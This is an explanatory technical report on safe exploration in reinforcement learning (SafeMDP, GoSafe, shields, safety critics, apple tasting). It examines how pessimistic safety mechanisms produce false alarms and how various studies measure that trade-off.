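SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a rover has to drive to a place before measuring it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this case in an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and the moves between states.

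SafeMDP adds a state to the set the rover may visit only if the state passes the certification rule, the rover can enter it in one move from the current set, and it can return to that set through states that also pass. The return may take many moves.

One of the paper's reviewers asked why the agent needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. Without one, it could get stuck. The rover can drive down a steep slope but can't climb one, so it could reach the floor of a crater without ever being in an unsafe state, then be unable to leave and continue exploring.

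At each round, SafeMDP updates the error bands and works out which states meet all three conditions. It picks the expander with the widest band and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path to take a reading. It stops when no expander's band is wider than a chosen tolerance. Its fallback is the safe set, where the rover always has another safe move, rather than a separate emergency policy like the ones some designs use.

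### What the guarantee covers

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never visits a dangerous state and eventually finds the whole region it can safely reach from the seed, to within a tolerance. The designer picks an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and a tolerance, ε, for how precisely the agent must know the safety of each state. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, both of these then hold:

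- Every state the agent visits is at or above the safety threshold.
- After a finite number of readings, the safe set contains every state that the agent could certify and visit, starting from the seed, if it knew safety to within ε. It contains nothing that perfect readings would not also have allowed.

SafeOpt has a similar guarantee, that it finds an option within ε of the best one in the region it can reach.

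The proof assumes that the seed is safe, that the cap and the roughness bound are correct, that the noise is limited, and that every move takes the rover to the intended state. If the error bands are too narrow, the agent may enter a dangerous state, and if they are too wide, it may stop exploring early. Halving the tolerance ε more than quadruples the paper's bound on the number of readings.

The theorem demands very wide error bands. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the best guess, where

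β = 2B + 300 × γ × (log(t ÷ δ))³

Here B is the roughness bound, t is the number of readings, and γ measures the most that t readings could reveal about the terrain. With 100 readings, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a γ of only 1, β is about 132,000, and the band extends more than 360 standard deviations each way. A rover with such a band would hardly leave its seed. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, explaining that this aims for safety at each round separately rather than over the whole run. They therefore tested a much less cautious agent than the one in the theorem.

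### Safe regions beyond a dangerous strip

The guarantee covers only the region the agent can safely reach from the seed, which can be much smaller than the full safe region. If a dangerous strip separates two safe areas and the seed lies in one, the agent will never certify any part of the other.

The certification rule makes this unavoidable. Suppose the rover stands 2 metres from the edge of the strip, where safety falls to 0, and the cap is 1 per metre. Safety can fall by at most 2 over that distance, so it is at most 2 at the rover's position. A reading of 2 certifies at most the next 2 metres, which end at the strip. The same holds from any position and for a strip of any width, as long as the cap is correct. Better readings let the rover get closer to the edge but never certify anything past it.

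Sui and colleagues show that this applies to any algorithm with the same information. An agent that can learn safety only to within ε, and otherwise knows only the seed and the cap, can't establish that any point outside the reachable region is safe. They conclude that no safe algorithm can be sure of finding the best option overall, so they judge SafeOpt against the best option it can reach. However long the agent runs, it will keep treating the safe points beyond the strip as dangerous.

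How much this matters depends on the task. A rover can't cross the strip safely, so it would gain little by learning that the far side is safe. A program that tunes a controller doesn't have to pass through the values in between. If settings of 2 and 6 are safe and everything from 3 to 5 is dangerous, it could switch directly from 2 to 6, but it doesn't because it has no evidence that 6 is safe. A designer who already knows one safe setting on the far side can add it to the seed.

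### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a model of real Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into 1-metre squares. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, a rise of about 58 centimetres per metre, but the safety threshold limited it to 25 degrees, or about 47 centimetres per metre. At the start it had no height data for the ground outside its seed.

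The rover started on fairly flat ground. On one side was a hill it could not climb, and on another was a crater it could enter but not leave. The Gaussian process modelled the heights with a lengthscale of 14.5 metres. The experiment compared the full algorithm with three versions that each lacked one part of it and with a rover that moved at random. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

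| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Safely explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of that area |
| No requirement to get back | Soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random movement | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

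The rover could keep going only with both the safety threshold and the return requirement, and the choice of expanders greatly affected coverage. Some safe moves near the crater remained off limits at the end because the Gaussian process did not have enough data to classify them as safe. More readings could have removed these phantom catastrophes, unlike those beyond a dangerous strip.

The 80 per cent is a share of the safely reachable area, not of all the safe ground on the map, and it comes from a single piece of terrain. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process's settings to make the rover both safe and reasonably thorough. Another of the paper's reviewers asked how to choose the lengthscale for ground whose heights are unknown, and how much a poor choice would reduce safety, but the experiment doesn't resolve either question.

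### Reaching the other side with a backup controller

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot reach separate safe regions while it learns to control itself. SafeOpt picks the controller's settings, runs the trial and measures the result only at the end. But a robot seldom fails at once. For example, a pole that starts to fall takes a moment to reach the ground, and another controller may be able to catch it before it lands.

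GoSafe works in three stages. It first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. It then varies the starting position as well, and learns from which positions a known safe controller can keep the robot out of danger. In the third stage, it can try any controller settings, including ones it has not certified as safe, while monitoring the robot. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known controller can recover, GoSafe switches to that controller. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new settings join the safe set, and the first two stages can restart from those settings.

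A switch doesn't prove that the new settings were dangerous, since the robot might have recovered without help. To correct some false alarms, GoSafe keeps a list of interrupted trials. When the set of recoverable states grows, it rechecks the list and can retry the settings from any trial it would no longer have interrupted.

Like SafeOpt, GoSafe needs designers to supply a safe seed, but it must also monitor the robot continuously and switch controllers in time. It is guaranteed to find the best settings only if those settings keep the robot, throughout the trial, inside the region from which GoSafe has learned to recover. If the best settings take the robot outside that region even briefly, GoSafe will interrupt them every time and never accept them. GoSafe also can't prevent immediate harm, such as pain from an electrical stimulus, which the patient feels before anyone could react.

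Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, with two controller settings to learn. They gave the first stage 20 trials and the second 100. In the third stage GoSafe interrupted most trials early, but it eventually found a second safe region, where the best settings were slightly better than any in the first. The pole never fell. A standard method that allows failures found similar settings in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe therefore used over 100 additional trials to avoid a handful of failures and make a small gain. That would not be worthwhile for a sturdy laboratory pendulum, but it could be for a robot that breaks when it falls.

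### Random motion and unknown objects

SafeMDP assumes that every move takes the rover to the intended place, which is unrealistic on sand or ice. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, S.S. Explorer, requires only that the designers know the probability of each outcome of a move.

This changes two of the conditions for entering a state. First, the robot must have cleared every place where the move might end, not just its target, so a robot that may skid has to clear more ground before it can make the same move. Second, the robot may now need repeated attempts to get back, as long as it can keep trying with some chance of success and no chance of leaving the cleared states, because it will then get back eventually.

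In one simulation on a grid, a move took the robot to its target 35 per cent of the time and otherwise to one of the two neighbouring diagonal cells. In 80 trials, S.S. Explorer always reached its goal and never entered a dangerous state. An older method that ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35 per cent of trials and entered a dangerous state in the other 65 per cent.

The guarantee is weaker when the robot isn't restricted to a grid. To keep the calculation manageable, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement of a safe way back, so the robot may get stuck. They also tested a relaxed version, which narrows the error band by 1 per cent each time the robot finds nowhere useful to go, down to a set minimum. The table shows the results of 425 runs per method. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

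| Method | Reached the goal | Entered a dangerous state | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Older method, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| S.S. Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Taking the randomness into account improved both safety and success, much as the laser scan did in the first section. Relaxing S.S. Explorer improved success but reduced safety. The robot reached its goal in 18 more runs out of every 100 and entered a dangerous state in 3 more. Given how many more runs reached the goal, most of those that had ended in neither outcome evidently failed because the robot was too cautious, not because the task was impossible.

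Shinde and colleagues also applied the method to a robot arm that must push past containers on a table. The containers look the same but have different weights and balance points, and tipping one beyond 18 degrees counts as a violation. The method records the arm's position relative to each container, so that earlier readings still apply after the container moves. It keeps a separate Gaussian process for each container and acts on the worst prediction among them.

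In simulation, the designers modeled their ignorance about the containers as random motion, at two levels. At the lower level, the arm reached the far side in 45 of 55 trials and tipped a container too far in 2. At the higher level, it succeeded in 42 and had no violations. The older method, adapted to the same task, succeeded in 20 and had 28 violations. The gap between the old and new methods is large, but the difference between the two levels is only a few trials and could be chance.

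In the earlier algorithms, SafeOpt and SafeMDP, a state that enters the safe set stays there. On the table, however, a safe position may become unsafe when a container shifts, so the set can shrink as well as grow. The arm may then have no safe way back. The method also doesn't model collisions between containers, so it could classify a push as safe even if it topples a container the arm never touches.

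## Shields and safety critics that block doubtful actions

A shield is a separate component that checks each of an agent's actions, so the agent can use almost any learning method. Conservative offline methods and Gaussian-process safe sets instead build caution into how the agent learns or explores. A shield needs a model of what may follow each action, and its designers have to decide whether it should allow an action when the model is uncertain.

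### Building a shield from a rule and a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to build a shield for a learning agent. The designers first write a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as "once a valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds." A program turns the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the agent has broken the rules. The designers also supply an abstraction, a simplified model that lists what could happen after each action but needs no probabilities.

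The program then treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. It works out all the states from which the agent can avoid losing, no matter what the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of these states. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield must therefore keep the car out of any state from which it could no longer stop in time.

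A water tank example adapted from *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the calculation. The tank holds 100 litres and must never be completely full or empty. At each step, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres, a closed valve lets in nothing, and 0 or 1 litre flows out. To protect the hardware, the valve must stay in each position for at least three steps, so opening it can add up to 6 litres before it can close again. The shield lets the controller open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres or less. It blocks opening at 94 litres or more, even though a tank at 94 litres would take at least three steps to fill.

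Designers can place the shield before the agent's decision, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the decision, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues intend the shield to interfere as little as possible, but its decisions depend on a model of the environment. This abstraction must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include things the environment never does. The shield is pessimistic because it treats anything the designers can't rule out as possible. Suppose they don't know the pump's limit and allow for an inflow of up to 5 litres per step. The shield then has to leave room for 15 litres, so it blocks opening the valve from 85 litres. If the real inflow never exceeds 2 litres, every block between 85 and 93 litres is unnecessary.

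In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) extend this to agents that can't see their exact state. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of those states it is in. They prove that a shield against bad states remains valid when its model contains transitions that never happen. The extra transitions can only make it more restrictive. They acknowledge that such a shield may be too protective, and they found that designers could phase it out after training without losing the agent's performance gains. They suggest doing this when the bad states are unfortunate but not critical to safety.

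### Allowing a small risk

If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank fills only if 2 litres flow in and nothing flows out at each of the three steps. In Waga and colleagues' example, the chance of this is 1 in 4 per step, so the tank has a 1 in 64 chance of filling, and this risk rises quickly with the level in the tank.

| Level when the valve opens | Chance of filling the tank |
|---|---|
| 93 litres | 0% |
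| 94 litres | 1.6% |
| 95 litres | 10.9% |
| 96 litres | 34.4% |

A shield that allows only actions that are certain to be safe blocks all but the first of these. A probabilistic shield with a limit of 5 per cent would also allow opening at 94 litres. In many environments every action carries some risk, so the first kind of shield would block them all.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid that problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

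δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any available action

The risk of an action is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state after taking it, assuming the agent then does its best to avoid one. The designers set the shield's parameter δ between 0 and 1 and can change it while the system runs. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

Suppose a taxi can choose among three routes with collision risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 1 per cent. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 0.4 per cent and blocks the third route. With δ at 0.1, it allows risks of up to 2 per cent and blocks none of the routes.

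The rule always leaves at least one action, but the amount of risk it tolerates depends on how risky the safest action is. If the safest action has a 40 per cent risk, a δ of 0.5 allows actions with risks of up to 80 per cent. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has some. At 94 litres the controller can safely leave the valve closed, so this rule blocks opening it, as the strict shield does. The paper's introduction describes δ as a permitted difference in risk, but the formal definition uses a ratio.

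Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots. The shielded agents broke the safety rules less often, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than unshielded ones. The shield's probabilities came from counting how the ghosts or other robots had moved, with no error band for small counts.

Checking actions one at a time does not limit the total risk of a journey. Suppose the limit for the whole journey is 10 per cent, and the agent meets two shortcuts in turn, each with an 8 per cent risk. Each passes the check, but taking both carries a risk of about 15 per cent. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the method of Jansen and colleagues has no formal safety guarantee and may violate safety in practice.

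Their own shield keeps a risk budget, which starts at the limit for the whole journey. Before each action, the agent divides its remaining budget among the states that might follow. After the first shortcut in the example, about 2.2 per cent is left, which is enough for the agent to take the second shortcut at random about 27 per cent of the time. The proof that the total risk stays within the limit, both in training and afterwards, assumes that the designers know the probabilities that matter for safety.

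### How many accident-free trials a shield needs

Designers seldom know these probabilities exactly, so they estimate them from data and attach an interval to each. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk is between 10 and 30 per cent, where the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the worst value in the interval and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses the best value and allows it. The robust shield applies the same pessimistic default as before, but uses the upper end of an interval instead of an estimate plus k times its uncertainty.

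The width of the interval depends on how often the agent, or someone else, has tried the action. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability p, independently each time. The chance of n trials without an accident is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run of clean trials is unlikely. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to 5 per cent:

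(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without an accident | 95% upper limit on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 58 | 5.03% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a shield allows an action only when the estimated upper limit on its accident rate is below 5 per cent, it blocks even a harmless action until there have been 59 trials without an accident. After more than a few dozen such trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many.

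Acceptable actions that sometimes cause accidents tend to need more trials. An action with a true accident rate of 2 per cent is well within the 5 per cent limit, but it has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without an accident. After one accident, the shield would need 93 trials in total to bring the upper limit of its estimate below 5 per cent.

A shield for a whole environment requires even more clean trials. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use intervals with both lower and upper bounds, which raises the requirement from 59 clean trials to 72. They also want all the intervals to be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence, so they allow each a smaller chance of error. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, this raises the requirement to 207 for each action.

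If these trials can come only from the agent's own actions, a strict shield blocks the first for the same reason it would block the fifty-ninth, so the agent never completes any.

### Robust shields that use data collected beforehand

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling every action in a simulator before training begins. The samples give an interval for each probability, and the shield uses the worst combination of values within them. If the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield allows keeps the total risk within the limit.

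They also prove an approximate converse, that for every policy that is safe in this worst case, the shield admits one that earns nearly as much reward. They contrast their shield with an earlier robust one that is overly conservative because it gives each state a list of allowed actions. To keep the risk within 10 per cent however the agent combines those actions, the list must exclude one of the two 8 per cent shortcuts in advance. The new shield keeps a risk budget and lets the agent choose which shortcut to take. This removes false alarms caused by the way the older shield combined actions, but not those caused by a lack of data.

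Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. They compared it with a shield given the true probabilities and one given only best guesses. The best-guess shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The robust shields met the limit. Their rewards were lower with few samples but approached those of the shield given the true probabilities as the number of samples increased.

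The method could not produce a robust shield for a slippery version of Pac-Man when it had too few samples, because no policy met the limit in the worst case. In another version of the method, the designers don't know which outcomes are possible, so they must assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur, because no number of trials can prove that an unobserved outcome is impossible.

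Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. By the formula above, 15 episodes without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 18 per cent, so the case for the shield's safety depends more on the proof than on these tests.

### Adaptive shields that learn during training

Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that cannot sample freely from a simulator. At the start, it knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It collects data as it acts and rebuilds its shield every 1,000 episodes. In the standard setting, the shield allows actions with an estimated risk of at most 5 per cent over the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose estimated risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest. At first, a robust shield uses this fallback most of the time, because almost everything looks unsafe without data.

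Brorholt and colleagues observed that a shield can fail to become less restrictive as data accumulates. A robust shield treats an action with too little data the same as one known to be risky, so it may block large safe areas from the beginning and prevent the agent from ever collecting the data needed to unblock them. Their solution is to let the agent pick a random action at 5 per cent of its steps, including actions that the shield would block, which leaves the agent unprotected when it tries them. With four actions to choose from, a particular blocked action is tried on about 1 visit in 80, so 59 trials take roughly 4,700 visits to the same state.

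The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. But a robust shield did not always produce a safer policy than an optimistic one. In an aircraft task, where the agent must keep its distance from another plane, the agent found a passable route early and used it often. The extra data narrowed the intervals along that route, which made it look safer than less familiar routes. The shield kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

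The length of the shield's lookahead also made a large difference in two of the environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In Gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well and may fall in. The table shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
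|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, the change was abrupt because the agent either takes the dangerous road or doesn't. In Gravity, each extension of the look-ahead reduced both accidents and reward. In the aircraft task, the look-ahead had little effect, and about 8 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe despite the shield's 5 per cent limit. A limit on each decision does not cap the risk of a whole episode, and the fallback can allow actions above it.

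Rebuilding the shield more often had mixed results. In Gravity, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 cut unsafe episodes from 8.2 per cent to none, but also lowered the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. In a task where an ant had to walk round a predator, more frequent updates raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0 to 9.7 per cent and lowered the reward from 6.06 to −10.74. One possible reason is that an early update restricts the agent to the few routes it has tried so far, when it has not yet found a good one.

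Waga and colleagues instead let the agent take any action it has never tried. Their shield blocks only actions that have led to undesired events or that a learned model treats as similar to those actions. The program learns this model by merging similar histories into one state. Early in training, the standard method often classified safe actions as unsafe, so they required more evidence before merging two histories. The shield significantly reduced undesired events during training, but the agent has to experience some before the shield can prevent others.

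### Learned safety critics

These shields need a manageable list of states, and a walking robot with many joints has too many states to list. A safety critic instead learns to predict harm directly from experience.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the safety of whole behaviours, such as driving to the next crossing. If each of 20 steps is 99 per cent safe, the whole behaviour has only about an 82 per cent chance of ending safely, which a check of the next step alone would miss. Their shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each behaviour by its estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an agent would choose two routes 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and the critic estimates their safety at 0.5 and 0.9, the new shares are about 45 and 55 per cent. The agent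 takes the doubtful route less often, but because the shield does not block it outright, the agent still gathers evidence about it.

In a simulated city, an agent that learned this critic during training had 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same behaviours. The experiment used correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The critic acts on its best estimate with no margin for uncertainty, so it is pessimistic about an untried behaviour only if the designers set a low initial safety estimate for that behaviour.

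In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) build more caution into the critic itself. They trained five critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would get through a set number of steps without failing. The combined score gives more weight to the most pessimistic of the five. If the score is too low, the shield makes the smallest change to the robot's action that it calculates will restore safety.

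One version of this shield predicts the robot's next state with a nominal model, a physics simulator with standard settings, and scores the predicted state. Ju and colleagues tested it on uneven ground with strong pushes, where the robot's motion departed from the nominal model. For about 15 steps, the predicted safety score fell as low as 0.5, while the score for the state the robot reached stayed near 1. The shield therefore corrected the robot's actions when there was little danger, which the researchers call "spurious risk alarms". The same mismatch could also hide a real danger. The evidence is a single run in the hardest conditions they tested, so it doesn't show how often such alarms occur.

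The other version leaves out the nominal model and learns the effect of each action from the robot's own experience. It worked better when the robot was pushed or on unfamiliar ground, but the first version worked better when random noise disturbed the robot's actions very often.

The best results came from a critic that predicted 25 steps, or half a second, ahead. One that predicted 50 steps tended to be too cautious on unfamiliar ground. It intervened more often, reduced the robot's reward and sometimes lowered its success rate. In the Gravity experiment, a longer look-ahead had at least made the agent safer. Long-range predictions are harder for a critic to learn, so the 50-step critic may have intervened when there was no danger.

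Ju and colleagues also compared the version without a nominal model with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls in humanoid robots. The table uses this report's terms because Ju and colleagues call missed dangers "false positives".

| | Critic of Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed dangers, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
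| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer dangers and warned earlier, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. These low error rates may be unreliable, because they are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy the paper reports, which is only about 55 to 62 per cent for both methods.

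### Raising the estimated cost

Other critics estimate the safety cost instead of the chance of failure. If a critic underestimates the cost of some actions, an agent that favours actions with low estimated costs will tend to choose those. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative safety critics, which bias the cost estimates upwards to counteract this.

One way to make a safety critic overestimate cost is to reverse the signs of the CQL penalty. Under the same assumptions as CQL's bound, a large enough penalty ensures that if a policy's average estimated cost is within the limit, its true average cost is too, though single actions may still exceed the limit.

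Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that an upward bias in the critic's cost estimates can also make learning harder. The agent improves its policy by following the slope, or gradient, of the estimated cost, which shows how to change an action to make it safer. If the critic gives every nearby action almost the same high cost, the slope is nearly flat and gives little guidance.

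The Uncertain Safety Critic varies the strength of its bias toward caution. For each recorded action, it measures how much the critic would change if that record changed slightly, and treats a large change as a sign of uncertainty. The bias is stronger where uncertainty is high, and it doubles where the estimated cost is also above average. As printed, the training formula raises the estimated cost of recorded actions relative to randomly chosen ones, so the extra caution falls on actions the agent has tried but whose costs are uncertain, rather than on actions it has never tried.

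After each update, a refinement step picks the most uncertain records and moves their estimated costs towards those of similar actions that the critic predicts with confidence.

Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's cost estimates with the true costs on CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach goals among hazards. The conservative critic had the largest gradient error, at 1.95, compared with 0.58 for a plain critic and 0.10 for the new one. But it was the best at separating safe from unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the plain critic and 0.08 for the new one. Its estimates therefore identified dangerous areas but gave the agent poor guidance on how to move away from them.

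The results for the agents themselves are less clear. The table shows the average reward and, after the slash, the average safety cost per episode.

| Task | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
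| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The table gives only uneven support to the claim that the conservative critic makes agents too cautious. Overcaution should lower both reward and cost, but the conservative critic's agents earned more reward than the plain critic's in four of the six tasks and had higher costs in four. On CarButton2, the plain critic's agents earned far less reward, averaging 2.48 against 6.45, though results varied widely between runs, with spreads of 3.32 and 2.44 respectively. Even on CarGoal2, where the conservative critic's gradient error was more than three times as large, its agents had higher reward and lower cost. FetchReach is the only task where the conservative critic clearly reduced reward, and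 cost rose there too.

The new critic beat the conservative one on both measures in three tasks, CarGoal2, CarButton2 and FetchReach. Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer safety violations, but their comparison for a figure of that size is with an agent that has no safety critic, on CarButton1. On that task, the conservative critic had a lower cost than the new one.

In tests without its refinement step, the new critic had higher costs in all six tasks. In the four car tasks, its costs also exceeded the conservative critic's, although its rewards were at least as good. Concentrating the bias thus gained reward in the car tasks but allowed more harm. The refinement step assumes, much as a Gaussian process does, that similar actions in similar states have similar costs.

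## Why false alarms go uncorrected, and how they can be tested

A safety critic that overestimates how dangerous an action is steers the agent away from that action, so the agent never collects the experience that would lower the estimate. Other pessimistic designs have the same problem. An agent that mistakes a dangerous state for a safe one discovers the error when it enters the state, possibly damaging itself, but an agent that avoids a safe state gets no evidence that it was wrong, so the false alarm can last for as long as the agent runs.

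### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized this one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In apple tasting, a learner sees one item at a time, accepts or rejects it, and finds out the right answer only if it accepted the item. In the standard version of the problem, it finds out either way. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with a packing plant, where a learner judges apples by their looks and has to taste one to know whether it is rotten. A spam filter gets similar feedback if its user never opens the spam folder.

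Suppose the plant starts receiving russets, whose brown skin makes even sound ones look rotten, and the learner's rule is to reject anything brown. With full feedback, it could change the rule after one mistake, but if it gets feedback only on the apples it tastes, it throws away every russet. To do better, it has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten.

When one of the learner's available rules is always right, *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a problem as learnable if the average number of mistakes per item can be driven towards zero, even when an adversary chooses the items. One-sided feedback can slow learning. In some problems, a learner with full feedback makes only a fixed number of mistakes however many items arrive, while an apple taster's mistakes must grow with the square root of the number of items. Nearly all early methods tasted at random, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting*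 presents the first widely applicable learner that doesn't use randomness. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which item to judge next, as a rover chooses which cell to consider.

These mistake counts treat eating a rotten apple and throwing away a sound one as equally bad, so a learner can accept the risk of tasting some apples. A rover that enters the wrong cell may never enter another. It too needs evidence about the cells it has labelled dangerous, but driving into them may be the wrong way to get it.

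### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same trap in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March argue that a learner that simply repeats what has worked can look averse to risk and novelty without being so, because it drops options that at first seem worse than they are. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such a learner corrects its overestimates, because it keeps choosing the options it overrates, but fails to correct its underestimates.

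Suppose a rover takes one noisy reading of each of 100 safe states, and the noise makes about 30 of them look dangerous. If the rover never revisits those states, they stay blocked permanently.

Further experience can add to the number of false alarms. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and the rover takes a second reading of the 70 states it still visits and blocks any whose average now falls below the safety threshold. This blocks about 7 more, for a total of 37. If the rover had instead read all 100 states repeatedly before blocking any, it would have blocked about 23 after two readings of each and about 6 after nine. Deciding after each reading blocks more states because an unlucky reading removes a state permanently, while a lucky one only keeps it available for the next reading. Repeated readings also help only if their errors are independent. Nine photographs from the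 same spot, for example, will all include the shadow that caused the first false alarm.

Denrell and March find that the bias weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, because these changes give a poor-looking option more chances. However, the learner also persists longer with options that really are poor. A rover that forgets a justified warning fails to predict a catastrophe. Denrell extends the theory to learners that choose a poor-looking option less often instead of dropping it. The adaptive shield that picks a random action at 5 per cent of its steps is one of these learners, so it probably weakens the bias without removing it.

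### Evidence from nearby ground

An agent can sometimes test whether a suspect state is dangerous without entering it. With Gaussian-process methods, it does this by taking measurements from neighbouring states already judged safe. The test assumes that safety changes gradually and that the designer knows roughly how gradually. It also can't show that states beyond a dangerous strip are safe.

### Letting a mentor go first

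When nearby states offer no useful evidence, the agent can hand control to someone it trusts and watch what happens. Cohen and Hutter build their idealised agent around this idea. They don't assume that any situation repeats, so the agent can't rely on counting visits to a state. Instead, it updates the probability of each of its world-models as evidence arrives and plans for the worst case among the most probable ones, using just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed β.

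An example with invented numbers shows how β works. A rover is choosing between an old route and a new one. The old route is worth 0.5 under every model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of the new route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.8 |
| C | 12% | 0.1 |
| D | 3% | 0.0 |

With β at 0.8, the agent considers only A and B, so the new route is worth at least 0.8 and the agent takes it. If β is 0.95, the agent also considers C, which lowers the worst case to 0.1. The agent then keeps to the old route, although the new one is worth about 0.75 on average over all four models. If A or B is correct, the agent is avoiding a danger that doesn't exist.

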